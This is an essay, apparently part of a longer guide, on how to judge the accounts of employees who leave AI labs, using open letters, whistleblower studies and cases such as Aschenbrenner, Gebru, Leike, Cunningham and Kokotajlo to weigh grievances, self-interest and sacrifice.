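If only the leavers are worried, either they know something the stayers don't or they are unusually anxious. If stayers share the worry, a critical account from a leaver is less of an outlier than it looks. Two open letters allow a rough test of whether stayers are worried, since current staff signed both.

Of the 13 signers of the 2024 letter, eight had left the companies they were identified with and five still worked at one. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, compared with two of the seven former employees. If those six anonymous signatures had been distributed at random among these eleven, all four current employees would have been anonymous less than 5% of the time. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that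 people found it riskier to speak while still employed.

In July 2026 far more people who had stayed signed a different kind of letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in case the world needs to slow it down. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,224 a day later. Akrolsmir's copy of the launch list has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

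*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, includes figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on launch day with the number of people at each company on LinkedIn. For the 2024 letter, Entrepreneur's figure of around 1,000 OpenAI employees that May is a roughly equivalent headcount.

| Letter | Company | Signers | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
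| *A Right to Warn* (current staff only) | OpenAI | 4 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are approximate. LinkedIn seems to overcount Anthropic's staff slightly, since the company's prospectus put the number at about 5,300 two months later, so the true share was probably a little above 10%. Google's share is probably too high, because the headcount looks like DeepMind's alone, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief who works with media companies at Google Cloud.

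The other 90% of Anthropic's staff didn't necessarily disagree, because signing is selective in the same way that speaking is. Some employees won't have heard about the letter on its first day, and some never sign anything. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The signatures set a minimum for how many employees were willing to back the request, but give little indication of the maximum.

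Signing this letter also carried little risk, at least at two of the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. An OpenAI researcher who signed was agreeing with their employer, whereas the four who signed in 2024 were challenging theirs. That may explain much of the eightfold difference between the two OpenAI shares, although the company had also changed a lot in two years. Even in 2026, 267 of the original 1,134 signers withheld their names.

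The signers also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Seventy of them left public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but that he had seen it put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to pace AI without proper care could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather see the attempt planned than improvised in a crisis. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who was still working at Anthropic as an operations manager, called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", which is as alarmed as almost anything departing staff have written. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

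The list also includes people who left their jobs within months. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee, and David Robinson, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni signed as OpenAI employees. All five gave prominent accounts that autumn, after they had resigned or OpenAI had fired them. In July, more than a thousand colleagues shared their public position, and most of those colleagues presumably still have their jobs.

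Staff who stayed share the leavers' worry that AI may soon move too fast to control. This is a reason not to dismiss a speaker's general alarm as the eccentricity of someone who couldn't fit in. It also means that the alarm doesn't distinguish those who left from those who stayed.

Neither letter shows whether a particular company breaks its promises or punishes dissent, because the 2024 signers asked for the right to criticise and the 2026 signers asked for a government programme. An anonymous survey of all staff about their own employer's conduct would be a better test, if it were run by someone they trusted and published with its response rate. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys for raising concerns about compliance. Without such a survey, a company's claim that its staff are happy with its approach to safety is about as hard to check as a leaver's claim that they are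 not.

### Why the staff who remain may grow calmer

Even a perfect survey of stayers would be biased, because departures change who is left to answer it. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared a similar process to the way physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the cloud's average energy. He argued that groups can behave like this after a shock. The doubters leave first, the moderating voices go with them, and those who remain become more extreme.

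Yudkowsky's main example was the doomsday cult in *When Prophecy Fails*, a psychological study from the 1950s, in which one member walked out as soon as the promised flying saucer failed to land. His evidence consisted of a few anecdotes, with no measurements. One reader replied with a summary of later research on failed prophecies, which found that most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. So there may be less growing fanaticism to explain than Yudkowsky supposed.

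Departures can lower the share of staff who are concerned about safety without anyone changing their mind. In a company of 1,000 people, 200 might be concerned. If 40% of them and 10% of everyone else leave in a year, 120 concerned people remain among 840 staff, and the concerned share falls from 20% to 14%. If the company surveyed its staff before and after, it could truthfully report that concern had fallen.

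The effect is much stronger in a small team. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 people left OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024. Their departure barely changes the average opinion in a company of 1,000 or more, but it nearly halves the group whose job was to object, so decision-makers may hear fewer objections.

Hiring can outweigh all of this. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000 while French-Owen was there, and after roughly a year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. If the imaginary company above also grew to 3,000, it would need 2,160 recruits. The concerned share would fall to 11% if 10% of the recruits were concerned, but rise to 26%, higher than before anyone left, if 30% were. At that rate of growth, most current staff are newcomers who were not around for the events that leavers describe, so their confidence is weak evidence about those events.

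People who leave one company may also gather at another, as Schulman and Leike did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. That would help to explain why Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at three times the rate of OpenAI's, though Anthropic also hires for belief in its mission, and its chief executive was near the top of the list of signatories. By July 2026 Schulman had left Anthropic too and signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

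To show that its staff had really become more confident, a company could track the same people from one survey to the next and publish the last answers of those who left.

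## Judge what a grievance does to an account

Many of the departing staff who speak out have first fallen out with their employer. A grievance can prompt an accusation or result from one, though readers who hear about the quarrel may decide that it explains the whole account. Blake Lemoine spoke out before Google dismissed him, while Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter after OpenAI had fired them.

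### How often grudges and moral motives go together

The closest thing to data on this comes from whistleblowers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, reading interviews and news reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motive. They marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was thin.

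| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) | 0 | 4 (13%) |
| Grudge | 10 (33%) | 11 (37%) | 9 (30%) |

Of the 30 cases, 26 involved a moral motive and at least 10 involved a grudge, so at least six people had both. All ten people with grudges may have had a moral motive too, since Beri and Baker never found that one was absent. Another nine cases were unclear about grudges, and if all nine involved one, the share would rise from 33% to 63%. So a reader who discovers that a whistleblower resents the company has learned little about whether conscience also played a part.

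These figures are rough. With only 30 cases, the share with a clear grudge could be anywhere from about 19% to 51% because of sampling error alone. Beri and Baker also had to infer motives from published sources, where whistleblowers have good reason to sound selfless. They tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of events and looking at colleagues who had kept quiet, but motives are still hard to infer from newspaper interviews.

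A more serious limit is that the sample contains only famous cases in which the report had an effect. It shows that people with grudges can be right, but not that they are right as often as anyone else. To judge that, a reader would need to know how common grudges are among people who make false allegations. If a third of them hold one too, a grudge makes no difference. If two-thirds do, learning about a grudge should halve the odds that an allegation is true, so 75% confidence would fall to 60%.

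In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they had identified behind 17 fraud cases that drug companies settled with the US government. Asked about their motives, eleven cited their own integrity, seven a wish to protect the public, seven justice, and five the fear of taking the blame themselves. Resentment was not among these four themes, although one person recalled being "angry they were trying to get me to do something wrong". The 26 received a median of $3 million each, and all denied that money had motivated them. The researchers acknowledged that people may have given answers that made them look good. The findings on moral motives match Beri and Baker's, but this is weak confirmation because both studies rely heavily on how successful whistleblowers describe themselves.

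Lawyers who defend drug companies complained on the Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) that the study left out everyone whose case had failed. They also pointed out that Kesselheim had been an expert witness against the drug company Merck. The bloggers were hardly neutral, but their complaint about the sample is correct, as anyone can confirm from the study's description of its methods. Their remark about Kesselheim's past work doesn't identify an error in the study.

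### Whether the concern or the grievance came first

The interviews are more useful as evidence of the order of events. Of the 22 whistleblowers who had worked for the company they accused, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 and told them to follow instructions. Eighteen said the company then pressured them, for example by giving them worse sales territories, threatening them or firing them.

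One employee had collected autopsy reports and an email in which the company's chief medical officer confirmed a side effect. The company responded by demoting the employee, who then decided to sue. A defence lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that a disgruntled, recently demoted employee had brought the case. The demotion explains the timing of the lawsuit, but the employee already had the autopsy reports before being demoted.

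For some of the 26, the grievance came first. They had gone to a lawyer about another problem, such as unfair treatment at work, and ended up suing over fraud. Their grievances helped produce the allegations, and the companies still settled.

In Beri and Baker's figures, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. The employer has time to retaliate between the first report and the last, and someone retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. In 20% to 30%, the whistleblower unjustly lost their job. The resentment that readers notice in a public account may therefore have begun after the first private warning.

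A concern that someone raised before the quarrel can't have been invented to avenge it. The earliest dated record of the concern, such as a memo, an email or a support ticket, is therefore worth comparing with what the person says after leaving. If the two match, the grievance has probably changed the account little. If the accusations have grown, the additions need more support. A missing record is weaker evidence against the account, because people usually lose access to their work email when they leave and may have signed an agreement not to publish what was in it.

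### Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing from OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until the company fired him in the spring of 2024. He gave his version that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long podcast interview with his friend Patel. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

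The following year a lawyer for the company questioned him about his views on AGI and whether he and his team were loyal. OpenAI then fired him and told employees that the main reason was leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

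OpenAI disputes the connection. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told *The New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation" (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, reprinted in The Star, 2024). *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists, which would be a more serious breach than asking three researchers for comments.

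The two sides may be describing different incidents, in which case OpenAI rebutted a claim that Aschenbrenner never made. The *Times* connected his memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied discussions of its technology. Executives told staff about it that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. In a longer version of her statement, quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with this incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. But Aschenbrenner described something that happened after he had joined and written his memo. According to a correction at the end of Patel's transcript, an earlier link in that passage also pointed to something other than the incident he meant.

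His claim that security was weak doesn't depend on his grievance over the firing. He raised it before he was fired, which Bourgeois confirmed when she thanked him for it. Other staff gave similar warnings, according to the people who later spoke to The Indian Express.

His claim about why OpenAI fired him is much harder to judge, because it depends on his memory of what people told him in private. He has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which he suffered for being right, and OpenAI has an equally obvious reason to deny that it punished someone for warning the board. He conceded to Patel that he had probably been annoying about security and not always diplomatic, and that the company had no obligation to keep him. Those remarks make him sound more sincere, but they don't establish what the company told him.

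Both versions could be nearly true. OpenAI may have fired him over the document and treated the earlier warning as a reason for a harsher penalty. In that case the company could say his concerns hadn't led to the firing, and he could say he would have kept his job without the memo. The written warning, the document and any notes from the final meeting would settle most of the dispute.

### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

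Gebru's case is harder because her quarrel with Google began before the dispute that ended her job there. Days before she left, she wrote to an internal email list for women and their allies, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her message in full. She described harassment and said that the year before, she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue the company. Her immediate complaint was about the paper on the risks of large language models. She wrote that a senior manager had ordered her to retract it within about a week, and that she could learn the objections only by having her manager read her a confidential document.

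Platformer also reproduces the reply to staff from Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper with reviewers a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for their comments. He also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had written that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for feedback, and that she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. Both accounts could be true, because she could have consulted widely and still missed the deadline for formal review.

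Most of the argument since has been about whether Gebru resigned. She had told Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless they could discuss the paper and its handling further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Dean told staff that she had set conditions for staying, one of which was to name everyone he and Kacholia had consulted about the paper, and that Google accepted her decision to resign. Gebru responded, in a statement quoted by Business Insider, "I hadn't resigned." She said she had asked for "simple conditions" and had planned to reply after her vacation.

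An email from Kacholia helps to explain the disagreement. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes her as accepting the resignation but adding that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", because she considered Gebru's message to the email list inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Dean criticised that message in his own email but did not mention that Google had used it to bring forward the exit, so the company's account was selective too.

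Neither Gebru nor Google disputes that she set conditions for staying or that Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. They mostly disagree about whether to call this a firing or a resignation. The exact wording of her conditions might support one description over the other, but Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that the email containing them had not been published.

Her grievance matters much more for some of her other claims than for others. She told colleagues that only about 14% of her organisation's hires that year were women, compared with 39% under one manager. Google could check both figures against its records, and her resentment has no effect on what they show. The paper came out in March 2021, so outsiders can also judge its arguments about energy use and bias. They can check Dean's criticisms against the published version too, though it may differ from the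 draft he rejected.

To test her suggestion that managers handled the paper this way because of who she was, we would need to know how Google had treated other papers that arrived late. Without those records, the long quarrel is a reason for caution about her interpretation, because she already distrusted the people making the decisions. It is also a reason for caution about the managers, who were judging a colleague whose lawyers had threatened to sue the company.

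### Why some laws disregard motive

Lawmakers have also had to decide whether to protect whistleblowers who bear a grudge. A British law of 1998 generally protected workers only if they made their disclosure in good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that someone could fail this test if they acted mainly out of personal antagonism, even if they reasonably believed what they reported. Parliament removed the condition in 2013. Workers must now reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest. A tribunal can't deny them protection for acting in bad faith, but it can reduce their compensation by up to 25%.

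The European Union went further in its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. According to recital 32, part of the preamble that guides how courts interpret the directive, a person's motives for reporting should be irrelevant to whether they are protected.

One argument for this approach is that the public benefits from learning about a real danger, whatever the informant feels about the company. Another is that a motive test gives employers a reason to investigate the person instead of the allegation. A motive test would also let a company provoke a grievance by retaliating and then use that grievance as a defence.

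The European Court of Human Rights still considers motive. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the prosecutor general's office had fired the head of its press department for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The judges set out six factors for such cases, including whether the information was authentic and whether the person acted in good faith. They wrote that an act motivated by a personal grievance would not justify particularly strong protection.

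The European Court of Human Rights kept good faith as a factor in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), a case about a PwC employee who gave clients' tax documents to a journalist. It accepted his good faith and ruled in his favour. Considering motive makes sense for the court because it has to balance free expression against an employee's duty of loyalty, and motive affects how much protection someone deserves. But the judges assess whether a document is authentic separately from why someone disclosed it, and readers of a departing employee's account mostly care about authenticity.

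### When a grievance should count

A grievance counts against an account when the reader has only the speaker's word or selection of facts, but it is no evidence against a claim that the reader can check.

How much a grievance should count against a claim depends on whether readers can check the claim in practice. Google could quickly verify Gebru's hiring figures, but the public can't unless the company releases them. Until it does, readers are relying on her and can reasonably trust the figures a little less than if a contented employee had given them. A grievance should count less against a specific claim that the company could easily refute. If Aschenbrenner had invented his formal warning, OpenAI could have said that it never issued one. In her quoted remarks, Bourgeois denied that his concerns led to his exit and disputed his description of the company's security, but she did not deny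 that the warning existed. This supports his account only modestly, since companies often avoid discussing personnel records.

One objection to this rule is that a grievance shapes what people notice, so their statements can all be true and still mislead. Suppose a team runs 20 safety tests before a launch and cuts two of them short. A departing employee who resents the company accurately describes only those two. Readers may conclude that the company routinely cuts its tests short, even though it completed 90% of them. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the mistake.

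The objection is correct, and it is why the rule covers the speaker's choice of facts as well as the speaker's word. To correct for that choice, a reader can ask how many tests there were in total and look for an account from someone on the same team who left on good terms. If neither is available, the two tests were still shortened, and that may matter a great deal if they covered the most dangerous capabilities. But they don't support a claim about what the company usually does.

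Resentment doesn't seem to be the usual reason that people notice wrongdoing. Of the 22 company employees whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, 16 discovered the wrongdoing after a career change. Ten had just joined the company and six had just been promoted, which doesn't usually make people bitter. Beri and Baker likewise describe their typical whistleblower as someone who was doing well in a large organisation. The interviewees were recalling events from years earlier, and later events may have altered their memories, but their accounts suggest that a fresh view of a practice is often enough to make someone question it.

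A grievance can even make someone a better observer of a particular problem. If managers brush aside an employee's warning, the employee has a reason to keep watching what happens next, while a colleague who wants a promotion has a reason not to ask about the two tests.

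## Identify who gains from the account

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, after eight months as a researcher, to start a company. The next morning he advised his former colleagues on X to sell their shares when they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. He had about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he couldn't sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. Roytburg (2026) notes in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho was arguing against his own investment.

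His new company gave him other interests, because it will sell training data to the same AI companies for work that calls for judgement, such as scientific reasoning. Ho told Roytburg that models lack "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running, and that the next gains would come from messy tasks whose results are hard to check. That could be a sales pitch, but it is also his stated reason for leaving, so he may have believed it before he started the business. His warning about valuations helps neither his shares nor his sales, since AI companies that are short of money will buy less data.

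A speaker can gain from one claim and lose from another, so a reader has to judge the speaker's interest in each claim separately.

### The interests to look for

| Interest | What it favours | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A job at a competitor | Criticism of the old employer, silence about the new one | Whether the complaint is older than the job offer |
| A company or fund of one's own | Claims that bring in customers or raise the value of its investments | What it sells or owns |
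| Shares kept in the old employer | Praise or silence | Whether the speaker can sell them, and whether the company can cancel them |
| Shares in a rival | Criticism of the old employer | When the speaker acquired them |
| Advocacy funding | Alarm about the danger that the funder cares about | Who the funders are and what they already believed |
| Publicity | Dramatic claims of any kind | Whether the speaker sought attention or someone leaked the account |
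| A wish to be rehired | Praise or silence | Whether the speaker later returned, or went to a close partner of the company |

Most of these interests take only a few minutes to look up, because people announce new jobs and nonprofits often name their main funders. A wish to be rehired is much harder to detect, because it mostly leads people to stay silent. Some speakers have several interests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, later started an investment fund that gains if AI advances as fast as he predicts, and Jacob Coxon's account raises questions about both his shares and the help he had with publicity.

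For many people who leave a leading lab, the largest interest is probably the shares they keep. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited by Fortune (2026). More than 600 current and former staff sold shares that October, according to Keegan's *OpenAI employees are cashing out their shares, dozens making $30 million each*.

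However, criticising a company rarely lowers its share price enough to cost a shareholder much. If Ho's post had lowered OpenAI's value by 0.1%, he would have lost $700. Owning shares discourages criticism mainly when the company can threaten to cancel them, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements until May 2024. It may also affect what people believe, because someone whose savings depend on a company has a reason to think well of it and may sincerely see less to criticise.

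### Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and test models. On 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public, Leike wrote on X that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day. On 28 May Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic.

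Leike therefore had an obvious interest in criticizing OpenAI. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company, so criticism of OpenAI's safety work helps it attract customers and staff. Leike may also have been negotiating with Anthropic when he wrote the posts, since he announced his new job only 11 days later. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended the posts by telling OpenAI's staff that he believed they could change its culture and that he was counting on them. He would be unlikely to write that if he wanted to lure them to a rival. But when he announced his new job, he invited readers to join his team at Anthropic.

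Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on how to control future ones. This was a real disagreement about research strategy, and it may explain why the team lost arguments over resources, but Altman and Brockman did not address his complaint about compute.

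Kahn (2024) investigated that complaint separately in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. Six people familiar with the team told him that it never received close to the promised 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds. Five supported Leike's account and said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. The sixth disputed the timing and said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

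The 20% promise covered four years, which makes the shortfall less damning. If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, the team would have received 5% of the July 2023 total each year, or about 4% by the time the team closed. "Never close to 20%" would have been true even on that schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that no one had told the team how to calculate the share, and that the promise might even have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

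daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, an aggregator's summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, gives the team's share as 1–2%. If that is a share of the same stock, OpenAI was behind an even schedule but not behind the slowest one. OpenAI closed the team in its first year, so the team could never receive the rest, although other safety researchers could have. The refused requests are stronger evidence for Leike than the percentage, because they show what managers did when the team asked for more.

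Kahn's sources also had a reason to stay quiet, and spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both. They may have been Leike's friends or shared his frustration, and nearly every research team wants more compute. Still, his job at Anthropic can't explain why six people described the same shortage. That job is a better reason for caution about his broader verdict on OpenAI's safety culture, particularly as a way to compare the two companies, because he had worked at OpenAI for years but not yet at Anthropic when he gave it.

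### Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message, which *Wired* reported in December 2025, that OpenAI's economic research team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Other outlets used stronger wording when they repeated this, and in Futurism's *Closed Book* the advocacy arm became a "propaganda arm".

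Four people close to the situation told *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that at least two members of the team had left. The company replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff on Slack that he was not against discussing "hard subjects", but that the company should build solutions as well as publish research about them.

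Neither response contradicts Cunningham. A team can study more topics while its managers grow more reluctant to publish bad news, and Kwon's message could come from a company that publishes everything or from one that holds a paper back until it has a solution to announce. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* lends Cunningham some support. It reports that OpenAI's chief economist, who ran the research, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control. This gave someone with a public relations job authority over the research, but it doesn't show that he blocked any of it.

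Cunningham had less to gain than Leike. He joined METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and doesn't sell a rival chatbot. METR's *Tom Cunningham* lists his work there as measuring AI capabilities and modelling how AI might speed up its own development. That work has little to do with whether OpenAI suppressed a paper about jobs. METR does benefit in a general way when people distrust what companies publish about themselves, because that makes outside testing more valuable. But it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, so a new employee who attacks one of those companies could make METR's work harder.

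He also addressed the message to colleagues, so publicity was an unlikely motive unless he expected a leak. The bigger weakness is that the four sources may not be independent of him or of one another. The economics team was a small part of OpenAI, and *Wired*'s sources could include people who had left it, or Cunningham himself.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, described a related problem when he left a year earlier. He complained that the company's limits on publishing had become too much, and attributed them to its high profile and the many angles from which it reviewed each piece of work. His complaint supports the claim that publishing was difficult, but not the more serious claim that managers held back bad news in particular. In his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he also called the company an exciting place for many kinds of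 work. He was planning to work on AI policy at a nonprofit, where a reputation for independence and friends at OpenAI would both be useful, so neither the complaint nor the praise clearly came from self-interest.

OpenAI could settle the matter by listing the economic studies that its staff proposed or finished in 2025 and explaining why it left some unpublished. Without that list, a reader can at least count the unwelcome findings in what the team has published since.

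### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares and the price of speaking

When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company. He said that his vested shares were worth roughly $1.7 million and that he was prepared to lose them all, according to a *New York Times* story in the NZ Herald. Time puts their value at about $2 million. Estimates can differ because shares in a private company have no daily market price. Kokotajlo estimated at the time that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. At the $1.7 million valuation, losing them would have left the family with at most about $300,000.

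Kokotajlo described the agreements to Kelsey Piper of Vox, whose report that May caused an outcry and led OpenAI to back down. Later that month he confirmed that he still had his shares. Obsolete's *End of an Era* dates the use of such agreements to 2019 at the latest and credits his refusal with exposing them.

His refusal is evidence of what he was willing to lose when he made the decision, even if he ultimately lost nothing. In April he had good reason to expect a loss, because he had read a contract that threatened one. OpenAI gave way only after his refusal had become news.

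The argument that such a sacrifice shows sincerity comes from the economics of signalling. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a costly act can reveal a hidden quality if people who lack that quality would not find the act worthwhile. A departing employee's sacrifice meets this condition if an insincere speaker would expect to lose more than they would gain from being free to criticise. With $1.7 million at stake and an even chance of losing it, the expected loss is $850,000, so someone who only wanted attention or a better job would refuse only if they valued the freedom to criticise at more than that. If Kokotajlo had thought there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, the expected loss would fall to $170,000, and his refusal would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

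An opportunist in Kokotajlo's position would probably have signed. He was a 31-year-old governance researcher, little known outside his field, and had no obvious way to make a seven-figure sum from criticism. Today he runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI escaping human control. He now has a professional interest in people taking such warnings seriously, which is a reason to examine his recent claims more closely. But he could hardly have counted on this career when he refused to sign.

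The signal would weaken if sacrifices like his became reliably profitable. Some readers of his posts suggested that AI safety funders should reimburse him, partly to encourage others to refuse such agreements. A standing promise of reimbursement would lead more critics to speak out, including some with little conviction, because refusing would no longer cost much.

A large sacrifice doesn't rule out every insincere motive, since a person who hates a former employer may give up a great deal to hurt it. The published record contains little sign of this in Kokotajlo's case. He says he urged Altman the year before to spend more on safety, and his farewell email was about whether OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

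Even a sincere speaker can be wrong. Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google after claiming that its chatbot was sentient, which few AI researchers believed. Being willing to give up money for a belief shows how strongly someone holds it, but people hold false beliefs strongly too. The more extreme the belief, the less the money matters. In June 2024 Kokotajlo put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. For someone who believes that, giving up $1.7 million to be able to warn people is an easy choice, whether the true probability is 70% or 1%.

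Kokotajlo has also revised some of the beliefs he held then. In 2024 he saw a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027, but by late 2025 he had moved that date into the 2030s. His sacrifice is good evidence that he really had lost confidence in OpenAI. A reader has to look at what OpenAI did to find out whether he was right to lose it.

### Whether warnings about powerful AI are advertising

Some critics of the AI industry think that alarmed former employees help the companies they leave, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology and turns them into warnings. These warnings also draw attention away from duller problems, such as errors and poor working conditions.

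Ho's remarks support part of this objection. He told Roytburg that most investors and colleagues were comfortable with the labs' enormous spending because they expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Many safety warnings describe the same prospect. A former employee who predicts it may therefore both alarm the public and reassure investors, whatever their intentions.

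Kokotajlo answered the objection in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He accepted that company leaders' talk of superhuman AI might contain a lot of marketing hype, but said that many researchers inside the companies believed it, as did many people outside them, including himself. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the warnings are a deliberate sales pitch, but it is less helpful against Vinsel's criticism, because a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. Researchers with shares also have a financial reason to believe that their employer is about to build something extraordinary, so outsiders' agreement counts for more.

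A stronger reply is that OpenAI tried to prevent such criticism by threatening former staff's shares, which it would have had little reason to do if their alarm were good for business. But the agreements covered all criticism, including kinds that are plainly bad for sales, so they don't show that OpenAI feared warnings about the power of AI in particular.

It helps to separate claims about the technology from claims about the company. Saying that AI will soon outperform every human researcher could help to sell shares, but saying that the company refuses its safety team's requests for chips could not. In the same interview Kokotajlo said that AI companies had largely chosen not to adopt strict security measures against foreign spies because these would slow them down against their rivals. No company would want its customers to hear that. The advertising objection is therefore a reason to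 seek outside evidence for a departing employee's claims about how powerful AI will become, but not a reason to doubt their account of how the company behaved.

It also doesn't show that the predictions are false. Fear of a hurricane sells plywood, and people still check the forecast.

### Whether rewards make reports worse

Readers often assume that someone who profits from an accusation is less likely to be telling the truth. American law offers a way to test this assumption, because it pays some whistleblowers very large sums. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case.

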